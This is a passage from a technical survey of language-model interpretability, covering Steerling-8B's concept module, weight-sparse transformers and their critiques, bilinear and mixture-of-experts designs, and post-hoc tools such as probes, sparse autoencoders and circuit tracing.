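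Interpretation and coverage depend on measurement. A leaking concept can meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth. For example, a variable called "sport" may have exactly the predicted effect but also carry information about gender. The definition also doesn't set a value for ζ, so a model whose concepts explain very little could meet it if the threshold were low enough.

### Does the cost grow with scale?

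Guide Labs trained four families of models to measure how much ability the module costs. One family predicts the next token in the usual way, another uses diffusion, and the remaining two add the concept module to each. For every family, the researchers set four computing budgets and trained four to six model sizes at each budget to find the size with the lowest loss. They then fitted two power laws, where C is the amount of computation:

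lowest loss = constant × C^a

best model size = constant × C^b

They also estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The brackets in the table show 90% intervals.

| Family | Loss exponent a | Size exponent b | Remaining loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
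| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.686 or 0.503 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The paper's appendix gives both values for the last size exponent, one in the text and the other in a table.

Guide Labs concludes that the module causes a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale. The offset is in the exponents, so the gap in loss changes with scale, and the models with concepts were catching up as computation increased. According to the fits, ten times as much computation lowers the loss of the next-token models by 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For diffusion models, the reductions are about 11% and 15%.

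Part of this is an artefact, as the paper acknowledges. The list of concepts is the same size in every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The smallest models perform unusually badly for the computation they use, which exaggerates the improvement as models get larger. The lower remaining loss is not a real advantage either, because a module that passes on the same hidden state gives an unlimited model no new abilities, and the intervals overlap.

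The range of training compute is also narrower than the "three orders of magnitude" stated in the paper. The experiments used from 6 × 10^18 to 3.09 × 10^20 arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50, and each power law was fitted to four points. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these amounts. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for it, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is a fairly good prediction for a model with concepts, but Guide Labs reports no model of the same size without them. The experiments are good evidence that the performance drop from adding concepts doesn't grow quickly in small models, but nobody has measured the drop at 8 billion parameters.

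### Comparison with other models

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size released between 2023 and early 2025, rather than with a matching model. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models, which only continue text, and on a different set of six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---:|---:|
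| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The paper reports that the base version of Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of its peers on average, although the peers used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is correct for the six peers' mean score of 57.8, but that mean includes two older models that Steerling-8B beats. It is 8 to 16 points behind the other four. The instruction version scores 26% below the mean of its peers and about 20 points behind LLaMA 3 and LLaDA. LLaDA is the closest in design because it is also a diffusion model.

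The concept module may not be responsible for these gaps. Guide Labs used less computation and made training mistakes that have little to do with concepts. It masked too much of the text late in the main run, after which the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training text also contained little mathematics or code. Mid-training raised MMLU from 29.8% to 46.4% and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.0% to 44.4%. A better-trained model with the same module would probably score higher, but we can't separate the module's effect from that of the other choices without a matching model that lacks it.

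### How much of the output do named concepts explain?

Guide Labs measures coverage with a score it calls concept contribution:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

Each term is a group's total contribution to a token's score. For "deduction" in the example, the result is (4.8 + 1.0)/6.5 = 0.89. Steerling-8B averages 0.876 after mid-training and 0.893 after instruction training.

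These figures include the unknown concepts. In the example, the named concepts account for only 4.8/6.5, or 74%, and Guide Labs doesn't report the known concepts' share for Steerling-8B. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to capture whatever the known ones miss, so the score could be high even if the known ones contributed little.

A high concept contribution also doesn't mean that concepts decided the next word. The choice depends only on the differences between token scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example, "formal tone" adds 1.2 to both words' scores, which counts towards concept contribution but doesn't affect the choice between them. In Steerling-8B, the residual supplies about 12% of the average score's magnitude, which could easily exceed the difference between the two leading words' scores.

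Removing the residual would make every output traceable to concepts, named or unnamed. Guide Labs tried this when training models with 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings, accuracy was about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. The model without the residual also had higher loss on new text throughout training. Guide Labs kept the residual because it could not tell how the damage would grow with scale.

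Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had a milder effect, with only small changes on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible because a model trained with a residual, but often made to work without it, may need it less afterwards. Both tests kept the unknown concepts, so they don't show what the model could do with named concepts alone.

### Do the names fit?

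Guide Labs tested the concept names in a small human study. For each of 100 concepts, it listed the words that were unusually common in text with that label. Nine people saw only these lists and tried to name the concepts. They judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27%, and none in 17%.

Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names taken from similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how Guide Labs chose them, so the raters did not approve every plausible name.

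The study supports the names as descriptions of the labelled text, but it did not involve Steerling-8B, so a concept's variable inside the model could still encode something else. To check this, Guide Labs found the tokens whose scores each concept raises most and had the language model Mistral rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial match and 4 a good match with some noise. Mistral had also written the tags and named the concepts, so its ratings are weaker evidence than ratings by people would be.

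Guide Labs also does not report a random-string test like the one used to find leakage in image models. Its independence measure detects only linear overlap between known and unknown concepts, and that overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training.

The paper's most surprising claim is that models become more interpretable as they grow. All four of its measures improved with computation: detection of the labelled concepts, independence, concept contribution and the match with names. But computation alone explains only 49% to 75% of the variation, and a fit that treats model size and amount of data separately explains 62% to 94%. For the overlap between known and unknown concepts in Steerling-8B, where lower is better, the simpler fit predicted 2.16 and the more detailed one 0.62. The measured value was 1.55. Guide Labs also designed all four measures, and three of them closely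 follow quantities that training optimises. The improvement in the fourth, the match with names, is therefore more informative.

### What stays hidden below the concept module

Even perfect concept names would explain only the model's last step. The 32 transformer layers below the module are as hard to read as those of any other model, and the paper states that its definition does not make every neuron or attention head understandable. The table for "deduction" shows that the "tax law" concept was active, but not how the transformer used the earlier words to activate it.

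This is a greater limitation for reasoning than for topic or style, because Atlas concepts mostly describe what a passage is about. Suppose the model has to choose between 41 and 42 as the answer to a sum. A concept such as "arithmetic" would probably support both numbers about equally, so the choice would depend on the unknown concepts and the residual. A reader would learn that the model was doing arithmetic but not whether it had done it correctly.

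Steerling-8B can also search its training text for passages whose representations are similar to an output's. This may help a reader find a likely source for a claim, but it can't show that the model learned the claim there, because the search does not estimate what the model would have produced without training on that passage.

### Steering the model through its concepts

Users can also change the output by strengthening or weakening a concept, which Guide Labs calls steering. The basic operation adds the concept's embedding, scaled to length 1, to the hidden state at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards:

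new hidden state = old hidden state + γ × concept direction

The strength γ depends on the concept, because some directions affect the output more than others. Suppose the user wants the most affected token's score to change by 6 points. If adding one unit of the direction raises that score by 0.5 points, γ is 12, and if it raises the score by 2 points, γ is 3.

A negative γ weakens a concept. Guide Labs also reduces the scores of tokens that the concept normally raises, but doesn't adjust the others, because subtracting the concept's whole effect would raise tokens whose scores the concept normally lowers. For the concept of academic and commercial publishing, those tokens included "problem" and "breakpoints".

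The exact sum covers changes inside the concept module, so it does not predict the effect of steering, which changes earlier layers and then passes through the rest of the transformer. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts did not activate at any strength, because training had not included such changes. The validity condition therefore failed. Guide Labs then added short phases to mid-training that trained the model to respond to injected concepts.

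Mistral rated the resulting texts from 0 to 2 both for how clearly they expressed the target concept and for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either average is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No steering, after the main run | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after the main run | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
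| Steering, after the main run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but produced worse text. Even after the extra training, the combined score was no better than the earlier version's score with the concept written into the prompt.

### An outside test on medical triage

Steering a model to write about a topic is easier than steering it to correct a mistake. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could fix errors in medical triage, the task of spotting patients who need urgent care. They gave Steerling-8B 400 short cases, including 144 that doctors had judged hazardous. The model detected 51 of the hazardous cases (35%), while Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model of similar size, detected 45%.

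The researchers then tried to correct Steerling-8B's errors on the 132 hazardous cases that a doctor had written. The model had missed 85 of them and detected 47. For each case, they chose the 20 concepts whose activations best separated detected hazards from missed ones and set them to various levels. The best setting was zero, which corrected 17 of the 85 missed cases but caused the model to miss 25 of the 47 it had detected. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 and caused 29 new misses, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

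For comparison, they steered Qwen with a direction computed from the trained model's hidden states on detected and missed cases. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and spoiled 4 of 65 correct detections. On this task, the post-hoc method was more useful than concepts built into a model.

The test was hard for Steerling-8B. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* notes that the model in its demonstrations was a base model, not trained to follow instructions, while Qwen had that training. Basu and colleagues also describe all 33,732 concepts as medical, but only about 8% of the Atlas library concerns medicine, so the concepts needed for triage may have been missing. They edited activations inside the module instead of using the layer-by-layer injection that Guide Labs had trained the model to follow. The instruction-trained version might respond better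 to the newer method. In the version they tested, an operator who found a missed emergency would have been about as likely to fix it by changing random concepts as by changing the ones that seemed relevant.

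## What does it cost to make a language model's connections readable?

The concepts at the end of Steerling-8B's computation have names, but the 32 transformer layers before them remain unreadable. Weight-sparse transformers are an attempt to make the layers readable. Training forces nearly all their weights to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others and a person can trace what feeds into it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models on Python code at OpenAI. The training uses no concept labels, so researchers have to work out what each part means from its connections and activity.

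### Training with almost no connections

Most of the OpenAI models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, and resemble GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Each training step first makes a small correction to every weight, as usual. The software then keeps only the largest weights in each matrix, by absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. For example, a matrix allowed two nonzero weights might hold 0.9, 0.02, 0 and 0. If the correction changes them to 0.9, 0.01, −0.03 and 0.005, the first and third survive, so a lost connection can return by replacing a weak one.

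The limit tightens gradually over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The researchers also limit activations, but much less strictly, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero at a time.

With so few connections, individual coordinates of the residual stream are more likely to mean something than in an ordinary transformer. A neuron in a sparse model reads and writes only a few coordinates, so it can't use a concept that is spread over hundreds of them. This makes it more likely, but not certain, that each concept will have its own coordinate.

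One component stays dense. It is a table that scores every possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs. The table has about 4 million entries, but each has an obvious meaning.

### Finding the circuit for one task

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python. In one, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because different code can follow each.

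For every task, a pruning algorithm looks for the smallest circuit that can do it. The circuit consists of nodes, which are single neurons, single numbers inside attention heads, and the points where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the stream. The nonzero weights between them are its edges. The algorithm leaves the model's weights alone and gives each node a switch, then adjusts the switches to minimise

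task loss + c × number of nodes kept

If c is 0.0001, a node is worth keeping only if it lowers the loss by more than 0.0001. A switched-off node stays fixed at its average value over the training text. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

Pruning ensures that each circuit is sufficient, meaning the model can still do the task with every other node frozen. Gao and colleagues found that the circuits were also necessary. Freezing only the circuits' nodes ruined performance, even though those nodes were a tiny fraction of the network.

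They also pruned a dense model that predicted general Python code equally well. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss.

### Closing a quotation mark

The clearest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and chooses the quotation mark that closes a string in Python code. A Python string can open with a single or a double quotation mark and has to close with the same kind. The model is given a bracket and an opening mark, followed by some text, and chooses the closing mark in two steps.

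1. Two neurons in the first MLP read the opening token. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. A later attention head uses the detector to decide where to look and the type as the value to copy. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing mark.

Attention works by multiplying a number at the current token (the query) by a number at each earlier token (the key) and turning the products into shares of attention. Suppose the query is 8, and the key is 1 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at five other tokens. The opening mark then receives e^8/(e^8 + 5), or 99.8%, of the attention. If the mark's type is stored as +1 for double and −1 for single, the attention head copies almost exactly that value to the end of the string.

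The researchers treated the query as a constant and checked this simplification on general code. Fixing the query at one value raised the loss by 0.000026, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147, so the constant reproduces most of the query's effect.

The two neurons and the two attention channels (one for matching and one for copying) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only nine. The other edges may serve other purposes. Only some of the nodes had the same meaning throughout the training text.

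### A failure predicted by reading the circuit

In another task, the model must predict whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. Python lists use square brackets, so a list nested in another ends with "]]". The researchers found that the model makes this prediction in three steps.

1. Each opening bracket writes a signal to three coordinates of the residual stream.
2. An attention head adds up these signals and averages them over all the tokens so far. It pays nearly equal attention to every token. The average, which the head writes to a single coordinate, is the model's measure of nesting depth.
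3. A second head compares this average with a threshold and supports "]]" only if the average is high enough.

The second step can fail because an average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the model predicts "]]" when the average is above 0.07 opening brackets per token, and "]" when it is below. After 20 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.10 and a flat list with one has an average of 0.05, so the model predicts both correctly. If the nested list continues to 40 tokens, its average also drops to 0.05 and the model wrongly predicts "]".

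Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the complete, unpruned model. The errors varied with the strength of the depth signal. They also predicted that stray opening brackets would have the opposite effect, and the model did close a flat list with "]]" when a code comment contained such brackets.

Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too. This suggests that they also count by averaging, though a shared failure could have different causes. Either way, researchers learned from reading the sparse model which inputs to try on networks they couldn't read.

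The researchers chose the three circuits they read closely for their apparent simplicity, so these circuits are not typical. Each took about a day of work, including removing leftover nodes by hand. The short account of the bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which together have 1,217 edges. The researchers explained the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, only in outline. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code sets its value, and another uses the name to find that place later.

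### What the readability costs

For a model of a given size, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with 10,000 nonzero weights has ten per neuron. A 2,000 by 2,000 matrix with the same number has five per neuron, so each neuron is easier to read, and training can choose from four times as many possible connections.

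More training text improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Circuit size also doesn't capture everything that makes a model hard to read. The bracket circuit's depth signal takes different values outside a list, inside one list and inside two, so a reader has to explain its strength as well as when it is active. When the researchers replaced every node in a circuit with a simple on-off switch, models with more nonzero weights generally tolerated the change better.

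The greatest drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. The 16-fold difference in circuit size is therefore between models that are equal in ability but not in the computation they use.

Much of the inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way, but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits. Scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks, and skipping the zeros on the slower circuits saves time only if fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. Training also has to calculate corrections for the zero weights, because any of them might become large enough to keep. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse networks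 would need extra wiring and could not make them as efficient as dense networks.

They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier ability. They propose, at most, a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Later work has not closed this gap. The models in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) have five layers and a stream of only 256 numbers, and their neurons mostly capture simple grammar and storytelling conventions.

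In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the OpenAI project writes that having to train a special model is a downside, but that the team accepted it because the resulting circuits are so clean. The sparse models are therefore better seen as tools for studying networks than as replacements for them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

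### Tying a sparse model to a dense one

One way to avoid these drawbacks is to keep using the dense model and train a sparse one to follow its computation. A bridge before each attention layer and each MLP translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back.

The researchers trained for accurate translation between the dense and sparse models, and also trained hybrids of the two to match the dense model's output. A hybrid might run the first two layers of the dense model, cross a bridge and finish in the sparse one. They trained only hybrids with a single crossing, because the number of possible combinations doubles with every layer.

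A user can then edit the dense model through the sparse one. Suppose one activation in the sparse model is +1 for a double quotation mark and −1 for a single one, and the bridge translates each unit of it into (0.5, −0.2) in a dense model with two activations. Changing the mark from double to single changes the sparse activation by −2, so the dense activations change by (−1, 0.4).

Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer dense model. When they edited the signal for quote type, the probability of a closing single quote rose steeply, even though the text had opened with a double quote. They also edited the signal for whether a line should end in a colon, as Python requires after "while True" but not after "return True". The probability of a colon also rose, but less steeply.

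These two edits to a very small model don't show that the two models compute their answers in the same way. The sparse model here is a separate explanation of the dense one, so it can be unfaithful, like any post-hoc explanation. Training it also still takes a lot of computation. The researchers suggest reducing this by covering only a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusals.

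### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

A small circuit that does the task may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiments with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks about pronouns. Only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits on a third task, about question marks, and the difference was smaller than on the pronoun tasks.

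Drori then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the next word had to be "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. There was no reason to expect the model to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she" as the next words, needed about ten nodes.

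Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. Because the two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model was right on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender.

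Pruning can create such circuits because removing nodes changes what the remaining ones do. One cause is the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream has a length of 100 and several nodes together push it by 10 towards the right word, so the push is a tenth of the length. If pruning keeps only one of these nodes, which contributes 1, and shrinks the stream to a length of 2, the push becomes half the length. After rescaling, the circuit favours the right word more strongly than the full model does, even though the circuit has only a tenth of the evidence. When Drori kept the scaling from the original model, the circuits became much larger, but they did not always generalise better.

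Drori points out that these results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, while OpenAI froze them at their average values, which may be more faithful. But the OpenAI researchers acknowledge that their own circuits would fail a stricter test, in which an irrelevant node can take any value it has elsewhere in the training text. The 16-fold figure depends on pruning, so it is less certain than the bracket prediction, which they confirmed in the unpruned model.

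### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks altogether. They asked whether a short description could state when a single weight matters across all kinds of text. Their method removes one weight, finds the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and has a language model write up to 100 candidate descriptions as small Python functions. It scores each one as follows:

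recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight active only where the description applies − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

The inverse is the same calculation with the weight active only where the description does *not* apply. A good description has a recovery of at least 75% and an inverse of at most 25%, and applies to no more than half of all tokens. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the description was "the token is 'import' or 'from'". Removing the weight raised the loss by 0.00042. Restoring it only at those two words reversed all of that increase, and restoring it everywhere else reversed none.

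A description might fit only the text it was written from, so the researchers tested each one on ten further samples. Under the strict test, a weight counts only if its average score on these new samples is reliably high. The researchers also applied the method to two dense models, one with the same design as the sparse model from Drori's work.

| Model | Described on the original text | Passed the strict test |
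|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights in the MLPs. Without the new samples, the dense models would have looked much more readable than they are. Sparse models did better regardless of which language model wrote the descriptions, although that choice changed the percentages by up to 30 points. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed.

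Most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that nearly all parameters in a sparse model are explained if the zeros count too, but knowing that a connection is missing doesn't explain what the remaining ones do. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Most just list a few tokens. The Python functions could not express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so the method may have missed some readable weights.

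The study describes Drori's sparse model as a sparse core with a dense output head, and says this combination loses less ability than making everything sparse. That would be useful, because the core would stay readable while the head recovered some of the accuracy. But the study gives no figures for the advantage, and Drori's own post doesn't mention a dense head. The post describes the training as almost exactly copied from OpenAI's.

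### Cheaper designs

Other designs reduce performance less because they leave most of the connections in place. Softmax linear units, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, suppress the neurons in an MLP layer that have weaker inputs. They multiply each neuron's input by its share of a softmax over the whole layer, so inputs of 4, 1 and 1 become about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05. More neurons then respond to only one concept each, and the model predicts text about as well as before. But Barez and colleagues explain that the suppressed neurons still carry many mixed features at low strength, and that a later normalisation step can amplify them again. This rescaling undermines the apparently simple explanation, as it does in Drori's circuits.

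*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes MoE-X, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, the experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This is equivalent to one very wide MLP with most of its neurons switched off. The experts use ReLUs, and the router chooses the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons.

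Experiments on models trained on chess games, where the board shows what a neuron ought to represent, motivated the design of MoE-X. Each model was scored on how well its best single neuron detected each property of the position. A model with a wide MLP scored 0.53, while a narrower one scored 0.45 even with the help of a sparse autoencoder. On ordinary text, MoE-X predicted words better than GPT-2, a weak model by current standards. MoE-X also offers a different kind of readability. Fewer neurons are active at once, but each still has dense connections, so a reader may be able to name a neuron without being able to trace why it was active.

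Bilinear layers make the weights themselves easier to analyse. A bilinear neuron multiplies two weighted sums instead of passing one through a ReLU, so its output contains only products of pairs of inputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use this to rewrite any chosen output of the layer as

output = λ1 × (v1·x)² + λ2 × (v2·x)² + …

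Each v is a pattern in the input x, and each λ is the weight of that pattern. For example, the product x1 × x2 splits into the same two squares as in a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, one for x1 + x2 and one for x1 − x2. The formula is exact for every input, and researchers can calculate it from the model's weights without running the model on data.

Small networks that recognised handwritten digits needed only a handful of patterns per digit to stay within about 0.01% of the full network's accuracy. Many of the patterns looked like strokes of the digit. Bilinear layers also sacrifice little performance in language models, where Pearce and colleagues report the same loss for equal training time and a marginally higher loss for equal data.

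In a language model, the patterns can't be displayed as pictures, so Pearce and colleagues first had to extract features from the layer's activations with sparse autoencoders. They could then read from the weights how the layer combined those features, including a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not".

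## Can an ordinary network be read after it has been trained?

Concept modules, sparse weights and bilinear layers have to be in place before training. Post-hoc methods are applied after training and leave the network unchanged, so they can't make it less accurate, but their explanations may be incomplete or wrong. In their survey, Gao and colleagues divide these methods into those that only change the input and watch the output, and those that examine the activations in between.

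### Scoring the parts of an input

Input attribution scores each part of one input, such as a pixel or a word, by its effect on one of the network's outputs. The simplest version deletes one part and measures how far the output falls. Gradient methods use calculus to estimate the effect of a very small change to each part. LIME runs the network on many altered copies of the input and fits a weighted sum to the results. SHAP adds the parts one at a time, in many different orders, and averages how much the output changes when each part is added.

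These methods can disagree about the same decision. Suppose a fire alarm network returns 1 if it detects smoke, heat or both, and both are present. Deleting either one leaves the output at 1, so deletion gives each a score of 0. SHAP adds the two inputs in each possible order and averages the results. Whichever is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing, so each scores 0.5. Both calculations are correct, but the zeros are misleading, as single deletions were in Craven's network.

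It is also unclear what should replace a deleted word. Most language models, unlike Steerling-8B, have not learned to treat a mask as missing information, so their output may change simply because the altered text looks strange. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* adds that attribution often measures sensitivity to tiny changes rather than the effect of a change anyone cares about. Even perfect scores would cover only the input. A high score for "Dallas" in a question about a state capital doesn't show what the network did with the word.

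### Looking for a known concept

A probe is a small classifier that takes a layer's activations and predicts whether a chosen concept is present. Researchers run the network on labelled examples, record the activations and usually fit a weighted sum of them to predict the labels. Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, and the probe for harmful requests computes 2a − b and flags any score above zero. It flags a request with activations (3, 1), which scores 5, but not one with (1, 4), which scores −2.

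Barez and colleagues date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers used probes to test whether activations contained grammatical categories or sentence length. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues limited each probe to k neurons. When k is 1, the probe tests whether a single neuron is enough to detect a concept.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. In the heart-disease version of Craven's network, a probe on the inputs could detect chest pain perfectly, even though chest pain has a weight of 0.

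Changing the activations is a better test. Subtracting (2, −1) from (3, 1) gives (1, 2), which the probe scores as 0. If the network refused the harmful request before this change and answers it afterwards, the refusal probably depended on that direction. If it still refuses, it may be using another copy of the information, so a negative result is harder to interpret. Probes are also limited to the properties that people chose to label.

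### Finding features without labels

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes a layer's activations x, rewrites them as a much longer list z of mostly zeros, and rebuilds x by adding up one learned direction for each nonzero entry. If x̂ is the rebuilt version, training minimises

squared distance between x and x̂ + λ × sum of the entries of z

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features. (The entries of z are never negative, and the directions have a fixed length, since otherwise training could shrink z by making them longer.)

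In the superposition example, the three colour directions are red (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose x is (1.5, 0.87), which is two parts red and one part green. The three directions add up to zero, so three parts red, two green and one blue give the same x. Their losses differ only in the penalty. With λ at 0.1, the first description has a loss of 0.3 and the second 0.6, so training favours the one without blue.

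The choice of λ also affects what counts as a feature. With λ at 1, the correct description has a loss of 3, while 1.5 parts red alone has a loss of 0.76 + 1.5 = 2.26. The autoencoder would then get a lower loss by leaving green out, even though green is present.

People or language models name each feature based on the texts that activate it most. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Anthropic later applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and published the results in the Transformer Circuits Thread.

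### Tracing how features lead to an answer

Circuit tracing shows how one active feature leads to another, which a list of active features doesn't. Researchers first train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. They then build a replacement model by substituting transcoders for all the MLPs. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, uses transcoders whose features each read from one layer and can write to every later one.

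For one prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original network and hold them fixed. The influence of one feature on a later one is then a product:

influence = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

If a feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a later feature, it adds 1.5 to the later feature's input. Software draws these influences as a graph from the words of the prompt to the answer and removes the weak ones. It also adds "error nodes" for everything the transcoders failed to reproduce. Researchers then group related features by hand and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original network.

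A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". Swapping in features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". A probe could also have detected a representation of Texas, but the swap shows that the model used it.

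### How much of the network do these tools capture?

One test is to run the network on rebuilt activations and see how much worse it gets. OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computation. A small rise in loss can correspond to a cut that large. On the curve Guide Labs fitted to its ordinary next-token models, a tenfold cut in computation raises the loss by only about 15%.

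Replacement models are harder to make accurate because they replace every MLP at once, and the errors accumulate. Anthropic's largest replacement model for an 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on about half of the test prompts. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs showed only a small part of the mechanism. These figures date from early 2025, but they are too low for anyone to count on an explanation of an arbitrary decision.

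Tracing the network's own neurons avoids the reconstruction error. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. This counters the usual objection that too many neurons take part in each answer. They also built a circuit-tracing method directly on MLP neurons.

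### Are the features really in the network?

If an autoencoder discovers features that belong to the network, two autoencoders that start from different random numbers should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in 2025 on Llama 3 8B, with autoencoders of about 131,000 features, and only about 30% of the features matched. Unlike the conflicting explanations from equally accurate but different credit models, these explanations differ for the same network.

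In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on artificial data with a known right answer. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and combined about 20 at a time. They then trained four leading types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 features and the correct level of sparsity.

When every direction was equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the directions. One found just 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%, perhaps because it strictly limits the number of features active at a time. When some directions were much rarer than others, as seems likely in real networks, TopK found 43% and the others 7–9%. Nearly all of those were the most common ones. The list is therefore least likely to be complete for rare behaviours, including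 any dangerous ones an operator is looking for.

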